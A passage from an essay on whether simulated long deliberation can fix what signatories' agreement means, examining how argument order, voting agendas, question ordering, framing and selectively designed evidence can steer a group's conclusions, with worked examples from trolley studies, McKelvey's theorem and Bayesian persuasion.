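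Philosophers were no better than anyone else at resisting the effect of order, although the study was large enough to detect even a small advantage. Neither familiarity with the cases nor claimed expertise made a visible difference, and order affected philosophers who said they had already held a stable opinion as much as the rest. Ethics specialists seemed to be affected more than other philosophers, with the share rating the two cases alike going from 26% to 56% depending on the order, but there were only 99 of them, so the difference could be chance.

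Half the respondents, in the reflection condition, were told to consider arguments on both sides and different versions of each case, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the others, with a median of 98 seconds on the first trolley case compared with 49. They also rated the two cases alike less often, 39% of the time instead of 54%, but the order effect was no smaller.

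### What the trolley experiments establish

The 2015 study replicated the effect of order on judgments of particular cases but not on principles. Among philosophers, 59% endorsed the doctrine of double effect after seeing Switch first and 62% after seeing it second. This difference is the reverse of the original effect, and the margin of error excludes a shift as large as the original 16 points. However, the two studies differed in several ways, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman considered the sample too small for a fair comparison, since only 66 philosophers unfamiliar with the earlier research took the version closest to the original.

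Horne and Livengood (2017), in *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism*, object that order effects measured after people have seen everything differ from changes measured along the way. Someone who rates Switch after thinking about Push may have learned something from Push, which is not irrational. The case ratings were measured along the way. Endorsement of the doctrine was measured after all the cases, so it is the cleaner test of path dependence, but that result failed to replicate. Still, 77% of the philosophers in the 2015 study already knew both the trolley problem and the doctrine, so it is hard to see what they could have learned from seeing them again.

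Horne and Livengood also warn that memory, perception and testimony are sensitive to order, so rejecting every order-sensitive judgment would mean rejecting nearly everything. That seems right, so the size of the effect matters more than its existence.

In *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, Regina Rini raises a different objection to the 2012 study. She points out that philosophers have met these cases before and most non-philosophers haven't, so the two groups aren't doing the same task. She adds that moral theory is supposed to rest on what John Rawls called considered judgments, which are confident and stable over time, and that fleeting reactions to a questionnaire may not qualify. The 2015 study addressed this by asking participants how stable their opinions were, but their answers didn't predict who would be swayed. However, people may be bad at reporting the stability of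 their own opinions, and so may have considered judgments that they can't identify.

The designer of a simulation could avoid this by showing two copies of a participant the same unfamiliar pair of cases in opposite orders, and counting a judgment as considered only if both copies agree on it.

Some moral judgments may also be less sensitive to order than others. Andow (2019), in *Are intuitions about moral relevance susceptible to framing effects?*, notes that several other studies have found the same effect of order on Switch. He then asked people whether a fact, such as that an act would kill a bystander, counts against the act at all. He concluded that the burden of proof now lies with those who think such judgments are troublingly sensitive to framing, which he takes to include order. A deliberation might therefore be more reliable at settling which considerations matter than at settling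 how to weigh them. Still, in one of his experiments, 17% of people gave inconsistent answers across two trolley cases about whether the death counted against the act, and 20% about whether the lives saved counted in its favour.

### Reflective equilibrium

Philosophers don't usually take their first reactions as final. Many recommend reflective equilibrium, which Brun, Betz and Beisbart describe in *Reflective equilibrium* (2025). You start with your initial commitments on a subject and try to systematize them with a few principles. Where the two clash, you adjust one or the other, and you continue until they fit. Yudkowsky and Christiano hoped extrapolated people would do something close to this, so it matters whether the method removes the effects of order or preserves them.

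Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, built a formal model of the method. The reasoner tries to satisfy three demands: account (the theory should fit the commitments), systematicity (it should do so with simple principles) and faithfulness (the commitments should stay close to the initial ones). The reasoner alternates between changing the theory and changing the commitments, each time to improve the balance among these demands. DebateLab@KIT, the group of one of the three researchers, notes in a summary of the same title that the process always reaches a fixed point, where neither the theory nor the commitments need to change.

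Two copies of the same reasoner can each reach a fixed point without reaching the same one, as a toy version shows. One copy of B met Push first and thinks both acts are wrong. The other met Switch first and thinks only pushing is wrong. The first copy can adopt the principle "never kill one to save five", which is simple and fits its judgments perfectly, so it has no reason to change them. The second copy has three theories to choose from. Each theory's score for account is the share of cases where it agrees with this copy's judgments, and the doctrine of double effect gets a lower score for systematicity because it is more complicated.

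| Theory | Account | Systematicity | Score, equal weights | Score, simplicity favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never kill one to save five | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Always save the greater number | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Doctrine of double effect | 1 | 0.7 | 0.57 | 0.72 |

With equal weights of one-third on each demand, the second copy adopts the doctrine of double effect and stops there. The two copies of the same person now hold different moral theories because they met two cases in different orders. Each theory is in perfect equilibrium, so the method justifies the difference that the order produced.

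If the weights are now 0.6 on systematicity, 0.3 on account and 0.1 on faithfulness, the two simple theories tie for first place. If the second copy chooses between them by coin toss and then revises whichever judgment doesn't fit, it agrees with the first copy half the time. The other half, it decides that both acts are fine, and the copies disagree about two cases instead of one. So a preference for simple principles can undo an order effect, but whether it does here depends on the coin toss and on the weights the designer sets.

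Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, ran computer simulations of the full model and also found mixed results. Reasoners did not all reach the same result, but the process increased agreement. He concludes that reflective equilibrium allows for more than one justified position. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, got less encouraging results from their own model. Every reasoner was sure to reach an equilibrium, but it was surprisingly difficult to get a community to settle on a small number of equilibria, even under many constraints on how its members deliberated. Both papers study people who start with different views, not the order of arguments. But if order shapes a person's initial commitments, as the trolley experiments suggest, then copies of one person who hear the arguments in different orders start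 with different views, and the same results apply.

One could exclude unstable judgments from the start. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes a permissive view that allows any intuition into the process. Rawls's stricter standard would exclude wavering intuitions, probably including the verdict on Switch in the toy case. B would then begin with only the judgment that pushing is wrong, so both copies would have the same starting judgment.

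### Does longer reflection wash order out?

A defender of simulated deliberation can reply that all of this concerns short deliberations. If participants deliberated for centuries, they would hear every argument many times, and it would hardly matter which they heard first. Some of the models support this reply, but only under particular assumptions.

An ideal Bayesian who has seen all the evidence reaches the same conclusion whatever order it came in. Enough new evidence can also overcome a bad start, provided that the reasoner hasn't ruled out the truth and the evidence keeps distinguishing between the hypotheses. Such evidence could keep arriving for a long time on whether a piece of software feels, but it is less clear that it could on what "flourishing lives" means. And if participants' current views guide which arguments they look for next, different orders will lead them to different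 material, so they will no longer have the same evidence.

The results are more mixed in the belief-adjustment model. Suppose C hears one argument for x and one against, in the same order every round, and both have strength 0.5 in the first round. The effect of order is the difference between where C ends up when the argument for x comes first and where C ends up when it comes second.

| Strength of each argument in successive rounds | Gap after 1 round | After 10 | After 100 |
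|---|---|---|---|
| Constant: 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 … | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Fading slowly: 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 … | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Fading fast: 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 … | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

If the arguments never lose their force, C's initial belief soon stops mattering, but the last argument always matters. C ends near one-third if that argument is against x and near two-thirds if it is for x. If the arguments fade fast, the later rounds are too weak to undo the first. Order stops affecting the conclusion only in the middle case, where the arguments fade enough that no single hearing is decisive, but slowly enough that later hearings can still correct earlier ones. Hogarth and Einhorn's expectation that long series favour early items is closest to the bottom row. How quickly an argument really loses its force on the fiftieth hearing is an empirical question, and the answer may well differ between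 arguments.

In the formal model of reflective equilibrium, a reasoner that has reached a fixed point stays there however long it keeps deliberating. The two copies of B would therefore remain in their separate equilibria unless something from outside intervened, such as a new case that one of their theories handles badly, or a rule that makes them start again from the other copy's commitments.

The experiments on people cannot settle the matter. Training did not remove recency in the 1993 study, and doubling the time for reflection did not reduce order effects among Schwitzgebel and Cushman's philosophers. But that increase was only from 49 seconds to 98, and it would be rash to extrapolate from it to centuries. A philosopher with a year to spend on Push and Switch could write out the case for each verdict, notice that order had swayed their first answer, and try to allow for it, or they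 might spend the year building a more elaborate defence of that answer.

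## How the agenda can decide what a group concludes

Suppose A, B and C have reflected for as long as they like, and their rankings will never change. They still disagree about what "flourishing lives" means, so they need to vote to turn their three rankings into one verdict. The order of the votes can then determine the outcome without changing anyone's mind.

A ranks the interpretations x, y, z, B ranks them y, z, x, and C ranks them z, x, y. If the group compares two options at a time, A and C prefer x to y, A and B prefer y to z, and B and C prefer z to x. Majority preferences therefore run in a circle, a pattern that the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century. If the group votes on two options and then compares the winner with the third, the designer has three agendas to choose from:

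| First vote | Second vote | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| x beats y | z beats x | z |
| y beats z | x beats y | x |
| z beats x | y beats z | y |

Whichever option enters last wins, because the only option that could have beaten it has already lost. The distance between any two of these agendas is 1, the maximum on the measure of procedure sensitivity introduced earlier.

The designer can get the same control by grouping the options. If people vote for the group containing their favourite, a first vote between x and the pair y and z eliminates x, because B and C vote for the pair, and y then beats z. Setting z apart in the first vote instead makes x the winner, and setting y apart makes z the winner. But if people vote to avoid their least favourite, setting x apart makes x the winner, so the designer also has to predict how people will compare groups of options.

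Most disagreements among three people over three options do not produce a cycle. If the three ranked the options at random, the chance of a cycle would be 1 in 18. Without a cycle, one option beats both of the others and wins under all three agendas. But cycles become normal when the options differ in more than one respect.

### McKelvey's theorem

Suppose A, B and C now have to decide what percentage of their reserve to spend this century and what percentage of that spending should go to research. A wants (40, 40), B wants (60, 40) and C wants (50, 60). Each prefers proposals that are closer, in straight-line distance, to what they want. The group starts at (50, 47), near the middle, and the designer proposes three changes in turn.

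| Policy | Distance for A | Distance for B | Distance for C | Who votes for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (50, 47), the start | 12.2 | 12.2 | 13.0 | |
| (50, 34) | 11.7 | 11.7 | 26.0 | A and B |
| (30, 44) | 10.8 | 30.3 | 25.6 | A and C |
| (74, 66) | 42.8 | 29.5 | 24.7 | B and C |

Every change passes by two votes to one, yet the group ends at a policy that all three like much less than the one they started with. Two more votes, first on (74, 15) and then on (1, 52), would leave the group spending almost nothing this century. If the designer instead put the starting policy back on the agenda after the third vote, it would win unanimously. The result depends on when the designer stops as well as on the order of the proposals.

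The political scientist Richard McKelvey proved that this can happen almost anywhere. The theorem in McKelvey (1976), *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, rests on these assumptions:

- the group decides between two policies at a time by majority vote;
- policies are points in a space with at least two dimensions;
- each voter prefers policies closer to their own favourite;
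- voters are sincere, which means that they vote for whichever of the two policies they prefer and ignore later votes;
- no policy is undominated, so for every policy there is another that a majority prefers.

Given these assumptions, a chain of majority votes can lead from any policy to any other unless an equilibrium exists, according to *Intransitivities in Multidimensional Voting*, an online explainer. In two or more dimensions, an equilibrium requires the voters' favourite policies to balance around a point in every direction. This happens, for example, if one voter's favourite is at the centre and the others form pairs on exactly opposite sides of it. A small change in one voter's view can destroy that balance and, with it, the equilibrium.

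The proof reflects the current policy across the line through the favourite points of A and B. The reflected policy is exactly as far from each favourite as the current policy is, so a point slightly closer to the line than the reflection gets both their votes. Each step in the table is such a reflection, across a different pair's line. With more voters, a majority of favourites must lie on the line or on the side away from the current policy. When there is no equilibrium, the designer can choose the lines so that repeated reflections carry the policy as far out as necessary. Once it is far enough out, a majority prefers the designer's target, so one more vote brings the group there.

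The result does not depend on using distance, a crude model of preference. In *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, McKelvey (1979) found majority paths between almost any two points, assuming only that voters' preferences vary continuously and that no two voters' preferences coincide locally. McKelvey also concluded that agendas can generally reach virtually any point, including "Pareto dominated points", policies such as (74, 66) that everybody likes less than some alternative.

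The theorem shows that a path exists, but to find it the designer has to know what the participants want. The path may also be long. If many participants' favourites are scattered fairly evenly around a centre, each outward step is small, so getting far from the middle takes a great many votes. These obstacles give a real legislature some protection. They may protect a simulated group less, because it may have time for millions of votes and its designer may be able to read participants' preferences directly.

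One familiar defence is to vote on each dimension separately. The middle value of 40, 50 and 60 is 50, and the middle value of 40, 40 and 60 is 40, so the group would spend half the reserve and put 40% of that into research. But somebody has to choose the dimensions, and that choice can change the result. If the group instead voted on the amount for research and the amount for everything else, again taking the middle values, it would set aside 24% of the reserve for each. It would then spend 48% of the reserve, half of it on research. Neither way of dividing the question is obviously right, and the order of the votes does not cause the difference.

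### Agendas in real committees

Plott and Levine (1978), in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*, studied the problem partly because they wanted to get their way in a large flying club they belonged to. The club was about to choose its fleet of aircraft by majority vote at a single meeting. Earlier discussions had narrowed hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, about which members held strong and conflicting opinions. Plott and Levine had a chance to shape the agenda. They concluded from their research that, within some range of circumstances, it appears possible to control a group's decision by controlling only the agenda, but they did not know how wide that range was.

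How a group narrows its options before the final votes deserves as much attention as the votes themselves. *Agenda Influence and its Implications* (1977) describes how groups often cut a long list of alternatives through committee reports, common consent or a chairman's decision before any set procedure begins. "Flourishing lives" has far more than three possible interpretations, so a group that compares only x, y and z has already dropped the rest and cannot choose any of them by voting among those three.

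*Communication and Agenda Influence* (1978) reports that experiments by the same two researchers left little doubt that the agenda can have a major influence when a committee eliminates options one after another. But the finding was clear only for committees whose members could hardly communicate. Members who can talk might discover that a majority wants an option the agenda is about to eliminate, and coordinate their votes to save it. The purpose of simulated deliberation is to let participants talk, so these experiments are weak evidence about it unless its rules also restrict communication.

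Committees also seem less erratic than McKelvey's theorem might suggest. *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule* (1978) reports a series of experiments in which members had fairly fixed preferences. The majority-rule equilibrium, the option that no majority would trade for another, predicted the results better than the other theories compared. Even when there was no such option, the committees' choices were more predictable than some theory suggested. This suggests that a group may stay fairly close to the middle when nobody designs the agenda to manipulate it. The finding is consistent with McKelvey's theorem, since he did not claim that committees wander across the whole space on their own.

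### Participants who look ahead

The voters in McKelvey's model treat every vote as if it were the last. Participants with centuries to think would surely anticipate the later votes, and this changes how they should vote.

When x meets y and the winner meets z, x would lose the second vote to z, but y would win it. The first vote is effectively a choice between z and y, and y wins because A and B both prefer it. A votes against x, A's favourite, because supporting x would lead to z, which A likes least. The same reasoning gives z when x enters last, and x when y enters last. Foresight changes which agenda produces which verdict, but the designer can still get any of the three.

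When there are more options, voters who look ahead can keep some of them from winning. Option A covers option B if a majority prefers A to B and every option that beats A also beats B. Around 1980, the political scientist Nicholas Miller introduced the uncovered set, the options that no other option covers. In 1984 Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast showed that if a designer fixes the whole sequence of proposals in advance and voters look ahead, the designer can obtain only options that are not covered by the default in force at the start. In 1985 Jeffrey Banks worked out exactly which options can win under such agendas. Each is at the top of a chain in which every option beats all those below it, and no option outside the chain beats everything in it.

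The uncovered set may look like an answer to McKelvey, because it often excludes much of a large policy space. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, show that it constrains a designer much less if the designer can choose each proposal after seeing how the last vote went. Their opening example happens to contain the cycle among x, y and z, with one more option added. Call it w, and suppose it covers any agent with preferences that appears on a register kept by the designer. The rankings are now

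- A: x, y, z, w
- B: y, z, w, x
- C: z, w, x, y
- the designer, who has no vote: w, x, y, z.

All three participants prefer z to w, since w is the same interpretation with an extra hurdle. If z is the default, it covers w, because only y beats z and y also beats w. A designer who had to fix the agenda in advance could therefore do no better than x, and could get it by proposing x first and y second. Voters know that rejecting x would lead to y, because y beats z, so the majority that prefers x to y accepts x.

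Now let the designer make three proposals, each in response to the votes so far. The designer proposes y, then x, then w, and all three pass even though everybody looks ahead. The reasoning runs backwards from the last vote:

1. In the last round, the designer proposes the best option that can still pass. This is y if the default is z, x if the default is y, and w if the default is x.
2. In the second round, if the default is y, accepting x leads to w and rejecting it leads to x. B and C prefer w to x, so they accept. If the default is still z, accepting y leads to x and rejecting it leads to y, so the proposal passes with the votes of A and C.
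3. In the first round, accepting y therefore leads to w, and rejecting it leads to x. B and C prefer w, so they accept y.

B and C would both rather keep z, but voting no in the first round would not keep it. If z survived until the last round, the designer would propose y, and A and B would accept. B cannot credibly promise to reject y, its favourite interpretation, so C cannot rely on B to defend z. Letting the simulated participants make binding promises could remove this difficulty, because all three would gain by agreeing to keep z if the only alternative were w.

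Ali and colleagues prove a general version for any finite set of options, assuming that nobody is indifferent between two of them. A problem is manipulable if, for every option except the designer's favourite, there is another that both the designer and a majority prefer to it. With n options and at least n − 1 rounds, the designer is sure to get the favourite from every starting point if the problem is manipulable. If it is not, there are starting points from which the designer cannot. In the example, if x beat both w and z, a designer who started from z could get no further than x.

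Real problems often meet the condition. It almost always holds in the standard spatial model with three or more dimensions, and it holds in many problems about dividing resources. Unless some voter has a veto, a designer can also make any problem manipulable by attaching side payments to the proposals. Under majority rule, three rounds are then enough. The designer must be able to offer payments but, in equilibrium, does not have to make any.

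The designer does best with a moderate number of rounds followed by a fixed end. Ali and colleagues note that the designer's power is severely limited in related models with no final round, because voters can always reconsider. If "long deliberation" means a thousand years and then a last vote, the deadline may help whoever controls the proposals. The model by Ali and colleagues assumes that everyone knows what everyone else wants. Participants who were unsure might vote more cautiously or be easier to mislead.

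Most of this theory concerns amendment agendas, in which each new proposal is put to a vote against the winner of the previous vote. According to *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes*, many actual legislative agendas, including some in the United States Congress, take other forms. If agendas can take any form that ordinary parliamentary practice permits, they have more influence over the outcome, even when voters are strategic. Simulated deliberation need not follow parliamentary practice, so its outcomes may not be limited to the uncovered set.

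### Questions that depend on one another

So far the group has chosen between rival options. A long deliberation would also have to settle many separate questions whose answers constrain one another. The order in which the group takes up these questions can change what it concludes, even if nobody votes strategically and no option is part of a cycle.

Consider three claims about the reserve:

- p: the reserve is larger than the signatories will need this century.
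- If p, then q: if the reserve is larger than they will need, some of it should go to research.
- q: some of the reserve should go to research.

A accepts all three. B accepts p but would save the surplus, and so rejects the other two. C thinks any surplus should go to research but doubts that there is one, and so accepts only the conditional. Each of them is consistent, but as a group they accept p, accept the conditional, and reject q, each by two votes to one.

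If the group takes the two premises first and treats them as settled, logic commits it to q. If it takes q first, it rejects q and must later give up one of the premises:

| Order of questions | Findings | Whose views these are |
|---|---|---|
| p, then the conditional, then q | p; if p then q; q | A's |
| q, then p, then the conditional | not q; p; not "if p then q" | B's |
| q, then the conditional, then p | not q; if p then q; not p | C's |

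The group has to answer the last question against its own majority, whichever question that is. Its findings always match one person's complete set of views, so choosing the order of the questions means choosing whose views prevail.

*A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions* (List 2004) analyses decisions of this kind. The underlying rule, which List's 2002 working paper of the same title calls "priority to the past", has the group consider the propositions in turn. The group follows its initial inclination on each one unless its earlier findings imply an answer, which it then accepts. Two orders can lead to contradictory findings on a proposition if and only if some of the initial inclinations imply the proposition and others imply its negation. Here the group is inclined to accept p and the conditional, which together imply q, but it is also inclined to reject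 q.

A weaker form of path dependence can occur when the group's inclinations are all compatible but incomplete. One order may then lead the group to accept a proposition that another order leaves undecided. For example, a group inclined to accept p and "if p then q", but with no inclination on q, accepts q only if it considers q after both premises.

The condition applies to individuals too. List imagines someone who finds each of these claims plausible when considering it alone: young people should be free to plan their lives after school; if so, compulsory national service is not justifiable; national service reduces crime among the young; and if so, it is justifiable. This person can validly conclude that national service is unjustifiable by starting from the claim about freedom, or that it is justifiable by starting from the claim about crime. An individual can resolve the conflict by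 noticing it and revising one of the claims. A group can't resolve it as easily, because each member's own views may already be consistent.

In another example, adapted from the philosopher Philip Pettit, a government has three ministers. Each wants to spend more on a different two of education, health care and defence, so every increase has a majority. The ministers agree that the country can afford any two increases without raising taxes, but not all three. If they vote on taxes first, they decide not to raise them and later reject whichever increase comes up last. If they vote on spending first, they approve all three increases and have to raise taxes, which every minister opposes.

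List proves that replacing majority voting with another rule cannot avoid the problem in every case if the new rule decides each proposition from the members' views on that proposition, treats members equally, accepts any consistent set of individual views and always answers every question. Path dependence also gives members a reason to vote dishonestly. When the reserve group takes the premises first, B can prevent q by voting against p, although B believes p. The group is then not committed to q and rejects it by majority. So the possibility of another order can distort votes even if the designer never uses that order.

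One way to avoid this problem is to require more than a bare majority. If k propositions cannot all be true, every consistent participant rejects at least one, so at least one proposition has at most (k − 1)/k support. A threshold above that level prevents the group from accepting all k. For the three conflicting views about the reserve, the threshold has to exceed two-thirds, and the group then accepts none of them. For 100 propositions that cannot all be true, it has to exceed 99%. If each of 100 participants rejects a different one, every proposition has 99% support, but the group can accept only 99 of them, and the order determines which one it drops.

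The agenda can influence what a long deliberation concludes because participants have to build on earlier findings. Even if the rules let them reopen any question, they can hardly reargue ten thousand questions before taking up the next one. The more findings they treat as settled, the more combinations of those findings can determine the answer to a later question, even when a large majority would have answered it differently. The order of the questions may reflect only what interested the participants at the time.

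Order would still matter if the group gave priority to its newest finding instead, because later findings would then override earlier ones. The group would also need a rule for choosing which earlier finding to give up. Settling every question at once does not always help either. For the reserve group, each of the three consistent sets of findings in the table overrules exactly one two-to-one majority, so the group cannot choose among them by counting votes.

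### Can discussion remove the cycles?

Defenders of deliberation can reply that all this assumes people's views are fixed. Discussion might bring those views into a pattern that produces no cycles, even if people still disagree.

The pattern is called single-peakedness. The options x, y and z can be placed on a line from the narrowest interpretation to the broadest. A ranking is single-peaked on that line if each step away from the person's favourite, in either direction, leads to an option they like less. The rankings of A and B fit this pattern, but C's does not, because C likes both ends better than the middle. The economist Duncan Black showed in the 1940s that if an odd number of voters all have single-peaked rankings on the same line, the favourite of the voter in the middle beats every other option.

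A convincing test for felt experience could change C's ranking to z, y, x. Then y would beat x with the votes of B and C, and beat z with the votes of A and B, so it would win under all three agendas, whether or not the participants looked ahead. C would still prefer z, so discussion would have removed the cycle without producing agreement on the answer. The participants would share a view of what the question is about, in this case how widely to draw a boundary.

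This protection doesn't extend to options left off the agenda. If the default were x and the designer offered only z as an alternative, B and C would accept z, even though a majority prefers y to both. Single-peaked rankings guarantee that y would win if someone proposed it, so participants need the right to add options to the agenda.

In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013), List, Luskin and colleagues tested the reply on data from Deliberative Polls. In these events, a random sample of citizens reads briefing material, discusses an issue in small groups and questions experts. Organisers survey the participants before and after. The researchers measured the largest share of participants whose rankings were single-peaked on one common line. For A, B and C this share is two-thirds, the lowest possible with three options and no ties.

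The share tended to rise after deliberation, especially on less prominent issues and among people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. Agreement about the answer did not generally increase, so it does not explain the change. These results support the reply, and they come from ordinary people talking for a short time. But signatories deliberating about what their own agreement means would probably resemble participants in a poll on a prominent issue, where the gains were smaller.

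A rise in the share may also leave the cycle in place. Suppose 40 people rank the options x, y, z, another 35 rank them y, z, x, and 25 rank them z, x, y. The share is 75%, and the majorities form a cycle. If 10 of the last group switch to z, y, x, the share rises to 85%, but 55 people still prefer x to y, so the cycle remains. It disappears only when more than 15 have switched, which puts the share above 90%. A designer relying on this effect would have to check the majorities directly.

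Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, used computer simulations to study when discussion helps. In their model, participants announce their rankings, and listeners revise their own to a compromise between what they heard and what they already thought. Deliberation tends to bring the group closer to a pattern that prevents cycles if listeners are open enough to other opinions, but if they are strongly biased towards their own, it tends to create incoherent group preferences instead of removing them.

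Preferences in that model are single-plateaued rather than single-peaked, which means roughly that people may be indifferent among several favourites. Once participants may express indifference, single-peakedness alone no longer ensures a coherent group ranking. A designer could perhaps make participants more open to others' views, but the participants would then represent the signatories less faithfully, and a stubborn signatory might fairly object.

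Discussion can also create a cycle by raising a new consideration. If C had started with z, y, x, the group would have chosen y. Suppose A then pointed out that nobody can verify felt experience, and C moved y to the bottom in response. C's new ranking would be reasonable, but the group would now have a cycle. Longer reflection might expose more such considerations. Participants who found that a question had two or more independent dimensions would understand it better, but they would also be back in the situation McKelvey described.

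Linked questions remain a problem even if discussion makes every ranking single-peaked. A yes-or-no question has only two answers, so it cannot produce a cycle and everyone's ranking of the answers is single-peaked, but the reserve group's answers to three such questions still conflict. A different pattern would help, in which the participants can be lined up so that, for every proposition, those who accept it stand on one side and those who reject it on the other. If the number of participants is odd, the group's majority views are then those of the person in the middle, and so are consistent. A, B and C cannot be lined up this way. Separating the supporters of each premise from its opponents requires A to stand between B and C, but A is the only supporter of q and would then have an opponent of q on each side.

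The reply also barely addresses groups that decide by consensus. Suppose A, B and C must all agree to accept an interpretation or to replace one they have accepted, and each prefers any of the three interpretations to none. If someone proposes x first, everyone accepts it because it is better than nothing. A, who likes x best, then vetoes any replacement. B does the same for y if it comes first, and C for z. The first option proposed therefore wins, whereas under majority voting the last one did.

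B might refuse x, hoping to get y, and then the result would depend on who could hold out longest. A group that kept talking until all its members sincerely agreed would avoid both problems, but its verdict would depend on who persuaded whom.

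## How framing and selected information move participants

Before participants can persuade one another, the designer has to give them a question and something to read. The designer can influence them at this stage by choosing between equivalent wordings, such as "a third will survive" and "two-thirds will die", by emphasizing some true considerations while leaving the others available, or by selecting which facts they see at all.

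Researchers often use "framing" for both wording and emphasis, and Druckman (2001), in *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, noted that they had no consensus on what a framing effect is. The differences between wording, emphasis and missing information matter here because a perfect reasoner would ignore changes between equivalent wordings and could correct for emphasis, but could not recover a fact that nobody supplied.

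### Equivalent wordings

In the best-known example, from Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), students imagined a disease expected to kill 600 people. The first group, of 152 students, chose between a programme that would save 200 people and a programme with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, and 72% took the certain option. The second group, of 155, chose between the same two programmes described in terms of deaths: either 400 people would die, or there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group took the certain option.

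The total variation distance between the two sets of answers is 0.5, more than twice the distance that order produced in the larger trolley study. If the groups were otherwise alike, at least half the students would have chosen differently under the other wording. Tversky and Kahneman also found reversals in choices about money, some of which involved real money.

The two wordings may not mean the same thing to the people who read them. The psychologist David Mandel reported in 2014 that most people take "200 will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "400 will die" to mean at least 400. On that reading, the certain option is better in the first version than in the second. When he specified that the numbers were exact, the framing effect vanished. So a designer who uses precise wording may remove part of the problem before the deliberation begins.

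Discussion may remove more of the framing effect. In 2004 the political scientist James Druckman gave some people a single wording of problems like this one. Others also read the opposite wording, or discussed the problem in small groups where members had read either the same wording or different ones. Reading the opposite wording or joining a mixed group often weakened the framing effect and sometimes eliminated it. Discussion among people who had all read the same wording reduced it less reliably.

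A designer who gives every participant the same briefing creates a group of that less protected kind. The participants might talk for a very long time before anyone restates the problem in terms of deaths. It would be safer to include both wordings in the briefing, or to give them to different copies of each signatory and let the copies confer. Either method works for any pair of wordings the designer has thought of.

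### Emphasis, and what happens when the other side comes later

Printing two versions side by side is harder when they stress different considerations, because neither version can be calculated from the other. Druckman and Nelson's *Framing and Deliberation* gives the example of a speaker who describes a hate group's rally in terms of free speech, which leads the audience to judge it on that basis. A speaker who talked about public safety would lead them to judge it on safety instead. Neither speaker has said anything false.

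The make-up of the group also mattered in Druckman and Nelson's study of opinions on campaign finance reform. Conversations eliminated the effect of the original framing among people who had been exposed to conflicting perspectives, but not among people with a common perspective, where the effect was unchanged. These results support simulated deliberation, provided that the participants do not all start from the same account of the question.

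Participants in those mixed groups met the competing views at nearly the same time. In a deliberation that lasts for centuries, participants will hear all sides, but perhaps decades apart. In 2010, Dennis Chong and Druckman examined shorter gaps in two experiments that varied the sequence of competing political messages. Competing messages that people received together cancelled out. When the messages came days or weeks apart, most people gave more weight to the latest one, because the effect of the earlier one had faded. People who processed the information more deliberately held on to the view they had formed first.

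Suppose the case for x raises support for x by 10 points, the case for y lowers it by 10, and each effect halves every month. If participants hear both cases on the same day, support doesn't change. If they hear the case for y a month after the case for x, support that day is 5 points below where it started. Both effects eventually fade, so a designer could reduce this recency effect by delaying the vote. But waiting doesn't help with people who hold on to their first view. Chong and Druckman found in *Counter-Framing Effects* that people who are motivated to form strong opinions in response to an initial frame tend to defend those opinions against later frames, and that the best way to answer a frame therefore depends on the audience.

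Modelled signatories are more likely to resemble this second group. If the designer gives them perfect recall, they will not forget the first case they hear, and the designer has presumably asked them to think hard about it. Hearing all sides eventually is then a weak safeguard. It would be better to present the competing cases in the same session, before anyone has announced a view.

### Persuading a perfectly rational judge

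Selected facts can sway even someone who is unaffected by wording and emphasis. Kamenica and Gentzkow showed this in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) with the example of a prosecutor who wants a conviction and a judge who wants the correct verdict. Both initially believe there is a 0.3 probability that the defendant is guilty. The judge values convicting the guilty and acquitting the innocent equally, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is above one-half, and the model assumes she also convicts at exactly one-half.

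The prosecutor chooses an inquiry, for example by deciding which forensic tests to order and whom to call as a witness. The judge knows what he chose and why, and the law obliges him to report the full result. If the inquiry is worthless, she always acquits. If it reveals the truth, she convicts 30% of the time. The prosecutor does best with an inquiry that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty and points to guilt with probability 3/7 when the defendant is innocent. For 100 defendants, the results are on average as follows:

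| | Inquiry points to guilt | Inquiry points to innocence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Innocent | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Of the 60 defendants whom the inquiry points to, half are guilty. The judge's probability of guilt in those cases is therefore

P(guilty | points to guilt) = (0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5,

which is just enough for her to convict. She convicts 60% of defendants although she knows that 70% are innocent.

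No inquiry can raise the probability of conviction above 0.6. The probability a rational judge assigns to guilt after the inquiry must, on average, equal her starting probability of 0.3. If she convicts with probability c, and only when she is at least 50% sure of guilt, then 0.3 ≥ 0.5 × c, so c is at most 0.6.

The inquiry also doesn't make her verdicts more accurate. She is right about the 30 guilty defendants and 40 of the innocent ones, or 70 out of 100. If she had ignored the inquiry and acquitted everyone, she would also have been right 70 times.

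A designer could do the same to a group that will include a certain kind of software under "flourishing lives" if the group thinks it is at least 50% likely to feel anything. If the group's estimate starts at 30%, a designer who wants the software included can supply a test that all feeling systems and three in seven unfeeling systems pass. Even if the participants are perfectly rational and know exactly how the test works, they will include the software 60% of the time.

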